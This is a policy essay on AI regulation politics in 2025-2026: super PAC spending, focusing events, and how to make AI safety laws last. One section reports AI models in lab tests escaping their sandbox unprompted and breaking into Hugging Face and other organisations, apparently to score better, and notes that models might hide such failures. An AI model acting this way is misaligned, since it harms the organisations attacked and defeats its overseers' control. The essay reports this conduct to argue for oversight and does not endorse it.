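A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. The group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected.

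Several groups spent on the other side. In October, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of California's two main AI safety bills. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the morning after the election. In those races, they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million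 on the winning side.

Most of this money came from the crypto industry, which spent over $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. White's figures for the nine losses add up to about $69 million from crypto groups and about $7 million from AI groups. The AI groups also disagreed with each other about regulation, so a combined total can't show which of them voters rejected, and individual races are more informative.

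| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th House district | Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act | Bores lost to another Democrat, Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | AI groups spent nearly $4.1 million for the Republican, Darline Graham | The Democrat won |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for the Republican, Laurie Buckhout, in her primary. Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | The Democrat won |
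| Colorado's 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican, Gabe Evans | The Democrat won |
| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for the Republican, Rhett Marques, in his primary | The Democrat won |

*Figures from White and from Hashim and Irwin*

The Democrat won each of the last four races, whichever side of the AI debate had paid for adverts. Public First funded the winner's side in Colorado and the loser in Alabama. A national swing toward the Democrats explains these results at least as well as voters' opinions about AI regulation.

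New York is Leading the Future's strongest claim to success, because the group spent $8.2 million there and its main target, Bores, lost. But the winner, Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The spending could still discourage future bills, because other state lawmakers may have noticed that sponsoring an AI safety law made Bores a target.

### Most of their candidates won

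Fairshake, the main crypto network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts 74 wins in the 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 wins in 18 competitive races. Picking sides by coin toss in 18 even contests would give 10 or more wins about 41% of the time.

A high win rate is therefore not evidence that the money persuaded voters, and the same would apply to an AI group that supported favourites. In the month before Hashim and Irwin wrote, Leading the Future spent about $4.65 million, mostly on uncompetitive races. It even spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored a bill to let the government shut down dangerous AI models.

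Spending on safe candidates may still buy influence. A member of Congress may be more willing to meet a group that helped with an easy campaign, and may hesitate to anger a group that can spend millions on the next one. White argues that crypto's influence depended heavily on this fear, and that the losses have weakened it.

The losses don't prove the adverts useless either, because a losing candidate might have lost by more without them. Money may have more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. That doesn't show the adverts caused those wins, but it suggests that supporters of AI safety laws should worry more about expensive primaries than about the industry's overall win rate.

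### From local anger to long-term measures

*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 jurisdictions voted against unchecked data centre development in ballot measures on the day of the midterms. This is stronger evidence than a poll, because people were voting on an actual policy, but politicians can learn little from it about voters' views on superintelligence. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) tested different approaches to building data centres, and the most popular one protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage.

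Jobs worry even more people. In a poll reported by International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026), 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Concern about child safety has already led eight state attorneys general to sue OpenAI, in October, over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Each of these concerns could build support for long-term measures or draw lawmakers' attention away from them.

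| Concern | How it could help | Where it could lead instead |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Local approval could depend on letting inspectors check large training runs | Companies build elsewhere, perhaps in countries that refuse inspections |
| Jobs | Taxes on AI could pay for safety research and share the gains | Lawmakers tax products while companies use stronger models internally to speed up research |
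| Child safety | Regulators and courts learn how to investigate developers | Lawmakers restrict addictive features and consider AI dealt with |

The data centre campaign affects frontier AI most directly, because developers need somewhere to put their chips. A local moratorium has much the same benefits and drawbacks as a national pause, except that when one county turns down a data centre, the developer may just build it in the next.

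Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to divide over these priorities. Progressives tend to favour moratoriums and worker protections, while more business-friendly members prefer agreements that benefit local communities. Others want to start with widely popular disclosure rules or limits on features that addict children, and another group supports independent audits of frontier models. One party insider described them as "various tribes warring in the dark". Voters will judge the results in 2028, so all of these groups have a reason to choose policies that people notice within two years, and audits are unlikely to be among them.

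One answer is to combine a visible benefit with a long-term measure in the same law. For example, a hypothetical data centre that draws 350 megawatts all year uses about 3 billion kilowatt-hours. A levy of half a cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $15 million a year. The government could give 100,000 nearby households $100 each and still have $5 million for inspectors to examine training runs, which few voters will ever hear about. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters would reward the $100 payments.

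The levy might also make local governments too willing to approve data centres, since refusing one would cost each household its payment. And a later legislature could keep the payments and dismiss the inspectors, probably without losing many votes. To make that harder, the law could stop the payments automatically in any year the inspections don't take place.

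## How incidents open and close the chance to act

Voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster, so long-term measures often have to wait until lawmakers are already worried. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon described how such moments arise, drawing on interviews with people working on American health and transport policy. He thought that before a government acts, people in it have to see a condition as a problem they should solve, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and the politics have to favour action. These usually develop separately, so a proposal can sit unused for years, and public alarm can fade before anyone has a proposal ready. A policy window is the short period when all three coincide.

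*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes how later researchers split the window into an "agenda window", when a government accepts that it should do something, and a "decision window", when it adopts a particular measure. Different people control the two. A viral post can help open the agenda window, but a committee chair or a president with a veto can keep the decision window shut.

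### Why many disasters change nothing

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the agenda. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, uses it only for sudden, harmful and unexpected events. They are also rare and hurt a particular place or community, and officials and the public hear about them at the same time. Even these events often lead to no new policy.

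Conditions strongly favoured reform after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Television showed oil-covered animals in what viewers saw as pristine wilderness, and Congress had already been debating oil spill bills for fourteen years. It passed the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months after the spill. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less effect. Part of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody died and there was no visible damage, so the industry could present the accident as proof that its layered safety equipment worked. Opinion on nuclear power was also already polarised.

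An event can also lead to a law that has little to do with what caused the event. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress couldn't easily regulate entertainment, it didn't run the schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. Congress settled for harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, more than a year before it set up a commission to investigate what had happened. Conservatives had wanted most of the act's provisions for years.

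Birkland argues that reformers have to get their proposals into circulation straight after an event, while opponents of change only have to wait until attention fades and people notice the drawbacks of acting.

### The rise and fall of attention, 2023 to 2025

The first surge of political interest in AI risk came without a disaster. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The one-sentence statement on extinction that ControlAI still shows to lawmakers followed in May. In July, seven developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*.

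In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they trained one and to share their safety test results. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* reports that six companies published their plans for managing risks at Britain's request. The Bletchley summit followed in November.

By early 2025, the American and British governments were talking mainly about competition. On 20 January, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June.

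Kingdon's account helps explain why so little of the American response lasted. Lawmakers were worried in 2023, but Congress had no worked-out bill on frontier models, and no accident renewed the worry. The EU already had a bill, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models while attention was high, and those duties became law in 2024 and remained after the mood changed. The two testing institutes, which had staff and agreements with developers, also lasted, as did the companies' safety frameworks, which California later made compulsory.

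### July to December 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models whose guardrails it had removed. Without being told to, the models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI took several days to realise they had escaped, and that they hacked other companies too. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, as early as April.

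| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack. Days later, OpenAI says its models carried it out |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers ask for tools to control the pace of AI progress |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12–14 September | Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks governments to pace AI development, and Trump calls the danger a hoax |
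| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October |
| 22 September | Trump opposes global control of AI at the United Nations |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the accord's promises |

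The break-in was a fairly weak focusing event by Birkland's definition. It alarmed specialists, but it hurt few people and produced no memorable pictures. As with Three Mile Island, people could interpret it in opposite ways. Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "warning shot", while an opponent of regulation could point out that the damage was small. Anthropic's discovery made the break-in harder to dismiss as one company's mistake. Kingdon noticed a similar effect in aviation, where the experts he interviewed brought up accidents only in 1979, after two deadly crashes within months of each other.

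Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) covers the August pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company paused again in September because a research model had gained limited internet access. A leading developer can evidently pause some of its work for two weeks and stay among the leaders. This is weak evidence that it could do the same with a pause of several months, because rivals would have much more time to catch up.

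Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in his resignation post. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate rather than fake. He thought it fell short under competitive pressure because researchers who see the dangers carry on, believing that a rival would otherwise get there first. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

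Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But on the day of the accord, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" and no legislation, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports. AI risk was on the agenda in Congress, but there was still no opening to pass a federal law.

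### Why the White House moved

Trump announced a safety accord 15 days after calling the danger a hoax. The accord contained only voluntary promises, but his reversal still needs explaining.

The break-in alone does not seem to have been enough. Trump's public position barely changed in the 54 days between Hugging Face's announcement and Coxon's resignation, although Congress was away for much of that time. The accord came three weeks after the resignation.

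Insiders' warnings had also failed before. Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI over safety in May 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic over safety in February 2026 got about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss than most because senior colleagues confirmed it. He had also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*), so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the power of its models.

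Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was public anger about data centres, which polls first found among a majority in February and March 2026. Research that Signé reviews gives this some support, finding that public discussion of AI on social media influenced Congress's agenda when it was about AI's economic effects, but not when it was about ethics. Electricity bills may therefore have made politicians more willing to listen to a warning about extinction. But the Hugging Face break-in also happened between Sharma's resignation and Coxon's, so comparing their two posts can't show whether the anger or the break-in mattered more.

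Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right.

The companies' requests explain the form of the response better than its timing. Anthropic had already proposed an industry-wide slowdown in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, but no accord followed. By September, several companies were publicly asking for oversight, so they could hardly refuse to sign a mild version of it. An accord also needed no votes in Congress, where *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found little agreement.

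The midterm date had been fixed for years, so the election alone can't explain why Trump acted in late September and not in July. It probably made doing nothing politically riskier, since rivals were publishing their own plans. Governors Gavin Newsom of California and Wes Moore of Maryland both announced AI measures in the two weeks before the accord, according to Cappelletti. If the election had been the only reason, the White House could have dropped the subject after 3 November, but Stan reports that it set the accord's first deadlines in December. By then, though, Trump faced a Democratic Congress and a presidential race in 2028.

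Britain had no general election due until 2029, but over 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence that same September. They had seen the same break-in and read the same resignation post. Lawmakers therefore didn't need an approaching election to take the subject seriously, though Trump may have.

The most likely explanation is that the break-in made the danger concrete, Coxon's resignation brought it to a much larger audience, and the election and the companies' willingness to sign made an accord the easiest response. Nobody can be confident about this, because everything happened within eleven weeks. Advocates should be wary of copying Coxon, since an equally sincere resignation in a quieter month might go almost unnoticed.

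### What to prepare before the next incident

Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, advises people who want to change policy to frame the problem, have a solution ready and act when policymakers have a reason to adopt it. The FRONTIER Act shows the value of having a solution ready. Its sponsors could introduce it a week after Hugging Face's announcement because an earlier version had been public since June. Separating it from a much longer draft probably helped too, since lawmakers can read and negotiate a short bill on one subject faster.

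Advocates can't know what kind of incident will come next, so they need several short drafts. The table gives some possibilities.

| Incident | Draft to have ready | What a rushed law might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into other companies' systems | Compulsory reporting, and a power to suspend the model while investigators examine it | Ban hacking tools that defenders also need |
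| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Screening of DNA orders, and limits on who can use certain biology models | Restrict ordinary medical research |
| A developer conceals that AI is running most of its research | Government inspectors inside the company, and limits on fully automated research | Make the company publish its methods, which would help rivals catch up |
| An official uses AI to spy on political opponents | Limits on government use, with approval from a court | Hand the same system to a different official |

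After an incident, governments should first seek the power to investigate it. Records disappear and staff change jobs, so a government that waits a year may never learn what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it investigates American plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it can criticise the regulator too. A power to suspend a dangerous AI model for, say, 30 days, with a right of appeal to a court, is also worth seeking while attention is high. Permanent technical limits can wait for the investigators' findings.

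An expiry date gives lawmakers a reason to correct a hasty law, but it may not be enough. Sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005, and Congress later made fourteen of them permanent. An AI law could, for example, require investigators to report within nine months and end the emergency powers after 24 unless Congress held a public hearing on the report and then voted to renew them. The investigation would then come before the lasting decision, whereas Congress passed the Patriot Act before investigating.

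Reacting to one incident can also leave a country less prepared for others. Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises research on Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. The research found that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had weakened the government's ability to manage natural disasters. After a hacking incident, a government might similarly move its best AI testers to cybersecurity and neglect biological risks or loss of control. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum budget for each area of testing.

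### If the first serious failure is the last

All of this assumes a warning comes in time. Suppose, for illustration, there is a 40% chance of a serious AI failure in the next ten years, and a 5% chance that the first such failure would be impossible to recover from. A government that waits for the first failure before acting accepts a 2% chance of permanent disaster, which laws passed after the failure cannot reduce.

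The break-in of July 2026 is some evidence that smaller failures will come first. But people can only look back on failures they survived, so a record of recoverable failures is less reassuring than it seems. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. The Claude break-ins that began in April changed nothing until July, because Anthropic hadn't noticed them. A more capable model might hide its failures deliberately.

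Governments can be slow to act even after a clear warning. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though bills had already been written. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, AI models would change a great deal in that time.

The case for waiting is that early rules are based on guesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and that a rule written for the wrong danger could make later rules harder to pass. Expensive measures also had little chance in Washington before July 2026, however strong the argument for them. These points matter much less for research funding and inspections.

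For stronger measures, a legislature could decide in advance what it will do if a particular warning sign appears. It could, for example, pass a law that halts all the largest training runs for 60 days if inspectors confirm that a model has copied itself outside its developer's control. A sceptic who considers this nearly impossible should expect the law to do almost no harm, while someone who considers it likely gets a faster response than Congress could manage afterwards. Both could therefore support the law without agreeing on the risk. The law would still need independent inspectors, because a developer that expected a 60-day halt would have a strong reason to hide the escape.

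## Making measures outlast the government that adopts them

A law that responds automatically to a warning sign helps only if it is still in force when the sign appears, perhaps several governments later. American AI policy since 2023 shows how quickly a measure can disappear and how much its survival depends on its legal form.

### Revocation

President Biden's October 2023 AI policy was an executive order, so President Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made developers report regularly on their most powerful models, but had not finished it when Biden left office. A finished regulation would have been harder to remove, because to repeal it an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review. Congress can still cancel recent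 regulations by a simple majority, as it did in 2017 with more than a dozen from President Obama's last months.

Trump's measures are just as easy to undo. The next president could end both Trump's order of 2 June 2026 and the Super Intelligence Force on the first day in office, in January 2029. CAISI is only a little safer, because no statute specifically creates it. Lawmakers proposed to change that in June 2026. The Great American AI Act would formally establish CAISI in the Commerce Department, according to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Trahan's office. A text from the House Science Committee would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up a similar centre. A hostile president could still neglect a centre created by statute, but would need Congress to abolish it.

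### The fight over state laws

State laws stay in force when the president changes, so they can serve as a backup. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Congress repeals a federal safety law within ten years, and an independent 30% chance that California repeals its own. The chance that both are repealed is 9%. If the federal law had overridden California's, repealing the federal law could leave no law in force until California acted again.

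Developers reply that 50 different sets of rules are expensive to follow, and that one state's legislature should not decide policy for the whole country. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version, but Blackburn then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had little reason to vote for a ban that was certain to lose. Supporters later tried to add the ban to that year's defence bill and failed.

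Trump then used powers he already had. On 11 December 2025, he ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute through the next year. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

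Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before any court had ruled on it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the act, and in May 2026 the governor, Jared Polis, signed a new one that EPIC said removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason, since Polis had doubts about the 2024 act when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once.

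Congress, unlike a president, can clearly override state laws on AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft would have blocked them for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

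The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, was narrower and would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers only in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. But someone would have to decide which laws are weaker. A state might require incident reports within a day, sooner than the federal law does, but accept a less thorough audit.

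### Why governments look only a few years ahead

The risk that a successor will undo a policy is one of many causes of political short-termism. In their 2021 chapter *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill divide these causes into three groups.

- **Knowledge.** Effects decades away are uncertain, so it is rational to give them less weight. Leaders also make avoidable mistakes, such as assuming that a new threat will resemble the last one. When Covid-19 appeared, some may have expected it to behave like SARS.
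- **Motivation.** People are impatient, and care most about themselves and those they know, none of whom will be alive in 2200.
- **Institutions.** Even a well-informed, caring politician needs votes and donations within a few years. Official cost estimates often stop after ten years, so a minister can make a programme look cheap by moving its costs to year eleven.

Governments cannot bind their successors, which makes voters doubt long-term promises. John notes in *Representing future generations* that later leaders have undone many of the institutions that governments set up for future people.

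### John and MacAskill's four reforms

John and MacAskill first propose research bodies inside government that would choose their own subjects and publish regular reports on long-term trends. Professional associations, rather than politicians, could select the researchers. The legislature might have to read the reports and respond. The researchers could also record who supported each policy and how it turned out, so a politician who ignored a warning might have to answer for it later.

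The United States once had a body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff called its reports useful or very useful. Congress closed it anyway by cutting off its budget of only about $22 million a year, but never repealed the law that created it.

A futures assembly would be a permanent panel of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens who advise the government on behalf of future generations. They would serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and would not have to raise campaign money or please a party. Their advice would not be binding, but a government that ignored a cross-section of the public would risk its reputation. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which advised on one issue at a time, led to the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Harris's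 *Summary* of the chapter explains that research bodies produce good information but lack the legitimacy that an assembly could provide.

Posterity impact statements would require legislators to publish a bill's long-run effects, much as motorway builders must publish a road's environmental effects. In the mild version, the sponsor of a harmful bill would risk embarrassment. In a stricter version, legislators would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage, and a bill's expected long-run benefits could offset its costs. A 2020 bill in the British House of Lords would have required public bodies to look at least 25 years ahead. John liked the bill but wanted no cut-off, because politicians could push costs beyond the 25 years.

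The most radical proposal is an upper house for future generations, which would have to approve every law alongside a lower house for people alive today. A lottery would choose the upper house's members, some from among experts, and their pensions would depend on the results of their decisions. In one version, the upper house of 2060 would set the pensions of members who served in 2030, knowing that a later house would judge its own decisions. A member who weakened AI safety rules to please a company could then lose income in old age. But the pensions add no reason to avoid extinction, since nobody would be left to collect them, and developers' limited liability has the same weakness.

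### Who would control these institutions

In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised the proposals for neglecting public choice, the branch of economics that treats officials as people with interests of their own. Riedel asked what would stop interest groups from capturing the research bodies, and why assembly members would serve future people when nobody could reward or punish them for it. Riedel also expected opponents of a project to use impact statements to delay it, as they already use environmental ones.

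John replied that governments already have more expertise than they can absorb, and need a source they can trust. Choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations, and replacing them often, would make them harder to capture. He acknowledged that the assembly has no strong mechanism for making its members care more about future people, but said it would remove pressures, such as fundraising, that stop people from acting on the concern they already have. John found the objection to impact statements the hardest to answer. An independent body could write them, but he was unsure that this would prevent obstruction.

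The replies are more convincing for advisory bodies than for bodies with power. An interest group has much more to gain from capturing a house that can block any law than from capturing a panel that the government can ignore. Professional associations have interests too, and in AI many of their members would work for developers. Impact statements could also work against their purpose, since an emergency law to suspend a dangerous model might have to wait months for an assessment of its effects on the next century.

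A separate objection is that nobody can verify what future people want. One delegate could argue that future people need AI to advance quickly to cure diseases, another that they need a pause, and no future voter could correct either delegate. Giving such delegates a veto would also transfer power from living voters to other living people who claim to speak for the unborn.

The best reply is to give these bodies a narrower task. Future people will almost certainly want to exist, to have a habitable planet and to be able to replace their rulers. A body that only warned about threats to these would have to guess much less than one that tried to make the future as good as possible. It would still have to judge which policies are threats, so the objection remains strong against the upper house but much weaker against a research body.

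Others think such bodies are pointless, because a public that cares about the future doesn't need them and one that doesn't care won't create them. *Representing future generations in the political process* replies that the same reasoning would make it pointless to give women the vote or outlaw discrimination. A body can also outlast the concern that led to it, as the AI testing institutes did after 2023.

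*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that longtermists underestimate ordinary markets and democracy. Marx correctly saw that early industrial capitalism was pushing wages down and concentrating power, but he did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. Goldstein and Salib would therefore adapt existing institutions, perhaps radically, instead of replacing them. Their argument favours advisory bodies over an upper house for future generations. It is less reassuring about extinction, which no later election could correct.

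### Four institutions that governments have tried

| Institution | Powers | What it changed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Could demand information from ministries, comment on bills and ask for time to do so | Raised long-term objections to bills, on health and the environment for example, but lasting effects are hard to identify | Parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law |
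| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Could investigate complaints, challenge official decisions in court and comment on bills | Helped to stop a power plant near the Tokaj vineyards | From 2012, a new constitution merged the post into a single ombudsman's office, where a deputy has less power to act alone |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Studies long-term issues and drafts parliament's reply to a report on the future from each government | Gave long-term questions a regular place in parliament, with little traceable effect on particular laws | Began as a temporary committee in 1993 and became permanent in 2000 |
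| Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 | Public bodies must set and pursue long-term goals. A commissioner can review them and make recommendations, which they must answer in public | Strengthened the case against a new stretch of motorway, which the first minister cancelled in 2019 | Still in force, but Labour led every Welsh government in its first ten years |

John and MacAskill conclude from Israel and Hungary that bodies with a veto or similarly decisive powers are still too partisan to survive an election. Neither country's institution had a formal veto over laws, though the Israeli commission could delay a bill by asking for time, which annoyed legislators. Hungary is weaker evidence because the governing party, after winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, rewrote the whole constitution and merged other ombudsmen at the same time.

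The Hungarian case also shows that a principle can outlast the office meant to defend it. The new constitution included a duty to protect natural resources for future generations. In 2018, the Constitutional Court relied on that duty to block a law that would have let people drill some wells without a permit.

Finland's committee has probably lasted because its members are sitting MPs from different parties, who have no reason to see it as a rival, but governments can ignore it. Wales is an intermediate case. Its commissioner opposed the motorway, but the first minister also objected to the cost, so the Act doesn't fully explain the decision to cancel it. In 2018, a High Court judge called the Act's main duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational", which makes it hard to enforce in court.

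Four cases, all mainly about the environment and social policy, are not enough to conclude that a long-term institution has to be weak to survive.

### The Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which followed the Big Ask campaign, has lasted while imposing much stronger duties. It originally required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. Ministers must also set a limit on emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years in advance, and publish plans for meeting it. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports each year on progress, and the government must respond.

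The committee can't block a law or close a power station. Ministers and Parliament make those decisions, so the committee is less of a rival to them than the Israeli commission was to legislators. But ministers who fall short have to explain themselves, and anyone affected can take them to court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's climate plans did not meet the Act's requirements.

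Britain's Climate Change Act has survived changes of government in 2010, 2015 and 2024. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, but the Act deserves only part of the credit, since much of the fall came from replacing coal, which cheaper gas and renewables would have encouraged anyway. The Act's survival owed a lot to agreement between the parties, as only a handful of MPs voted against it in 2008. That agreement has since ended, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won the next election. Repeal would need only a simple majority in Parliament.

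A government could copy this structure for AI. A law might require ministers to set safety targets every two years on the advice of an independent committee, publish a plan, and answer the committee's annual report. One target could limit the time developers take to notice that a model has escaped, which was several days for OpenAI in July 2026.

The comparison with climate policy fails on measurement, because AI has no single number that captures most of what matters. Carbon emissions do, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. An AI developer could learn to detect every model escape within an hour and still be training a model that nobody can control. The committee would therefore need several targets, and the freedom to replace any that developers had learned to game.

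### Rules that last and rules that can change

A law that is hard to repeal may also be hard to correct. Suppose a permanent AI law has a 5% chance of repeal in each four-year term, but its technical definition has a 20% chance of becoming outdated each year. The law has an 86% chance of lasting 12 years, but the definition has only a 7% chance of still being current by then. If the law expires every four years and legislators have a 70% chance of renewing it each time, it has a 49% chance of lasting 12 years.

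Legislators can make a law easier to correct in three main ways, which differ mostly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Tool | If the legislature does nothing | Best suited to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | The rule stays in force | Testing bodies and reporting duties | Legislators ignore the review |
| Expiry clause | The rule ends | Emergency powers and restrictions based on guesswork | A good rule lapses because of gridlock or lobbying |
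| Delegated power | A regulator can still change the rule | Thresholds and technical definitions | A hostile minister weakens the rule without a vote |

Expiry clauses are risky for measures meant to last, because opponents only have to prevent a renewal vote. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it, without voting to repeal it. An AI law with an expiry clause could easily lapse too. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

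An expiry date makes more sense for an order against one company. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. These rules would limit the damage if officials were wrong or were punishing a critic.

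Thresholds go out of date fastest, so it makes sense for legislatures to delegate the power to change them. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. California's technology department has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds. The summary doesn't mention a power to lower them. Raising a threshold exempts developers whose models have become ordinary, but regulators would need to lower it as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

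If an under secretary has delegated power to change the thresholds, a president who wants no regulation could appoint one who raises them until they cover nobody. Congress could require published advice from an independent committee before any change, as Britain's Climate Change Act does for its 2050 target. In 2019, after such advice, ministers raised that target from an 80% cut to net zero through an order that Parliament approved, without having to replace the Act. Congress would also have to define the power carefully, because in 2024 American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

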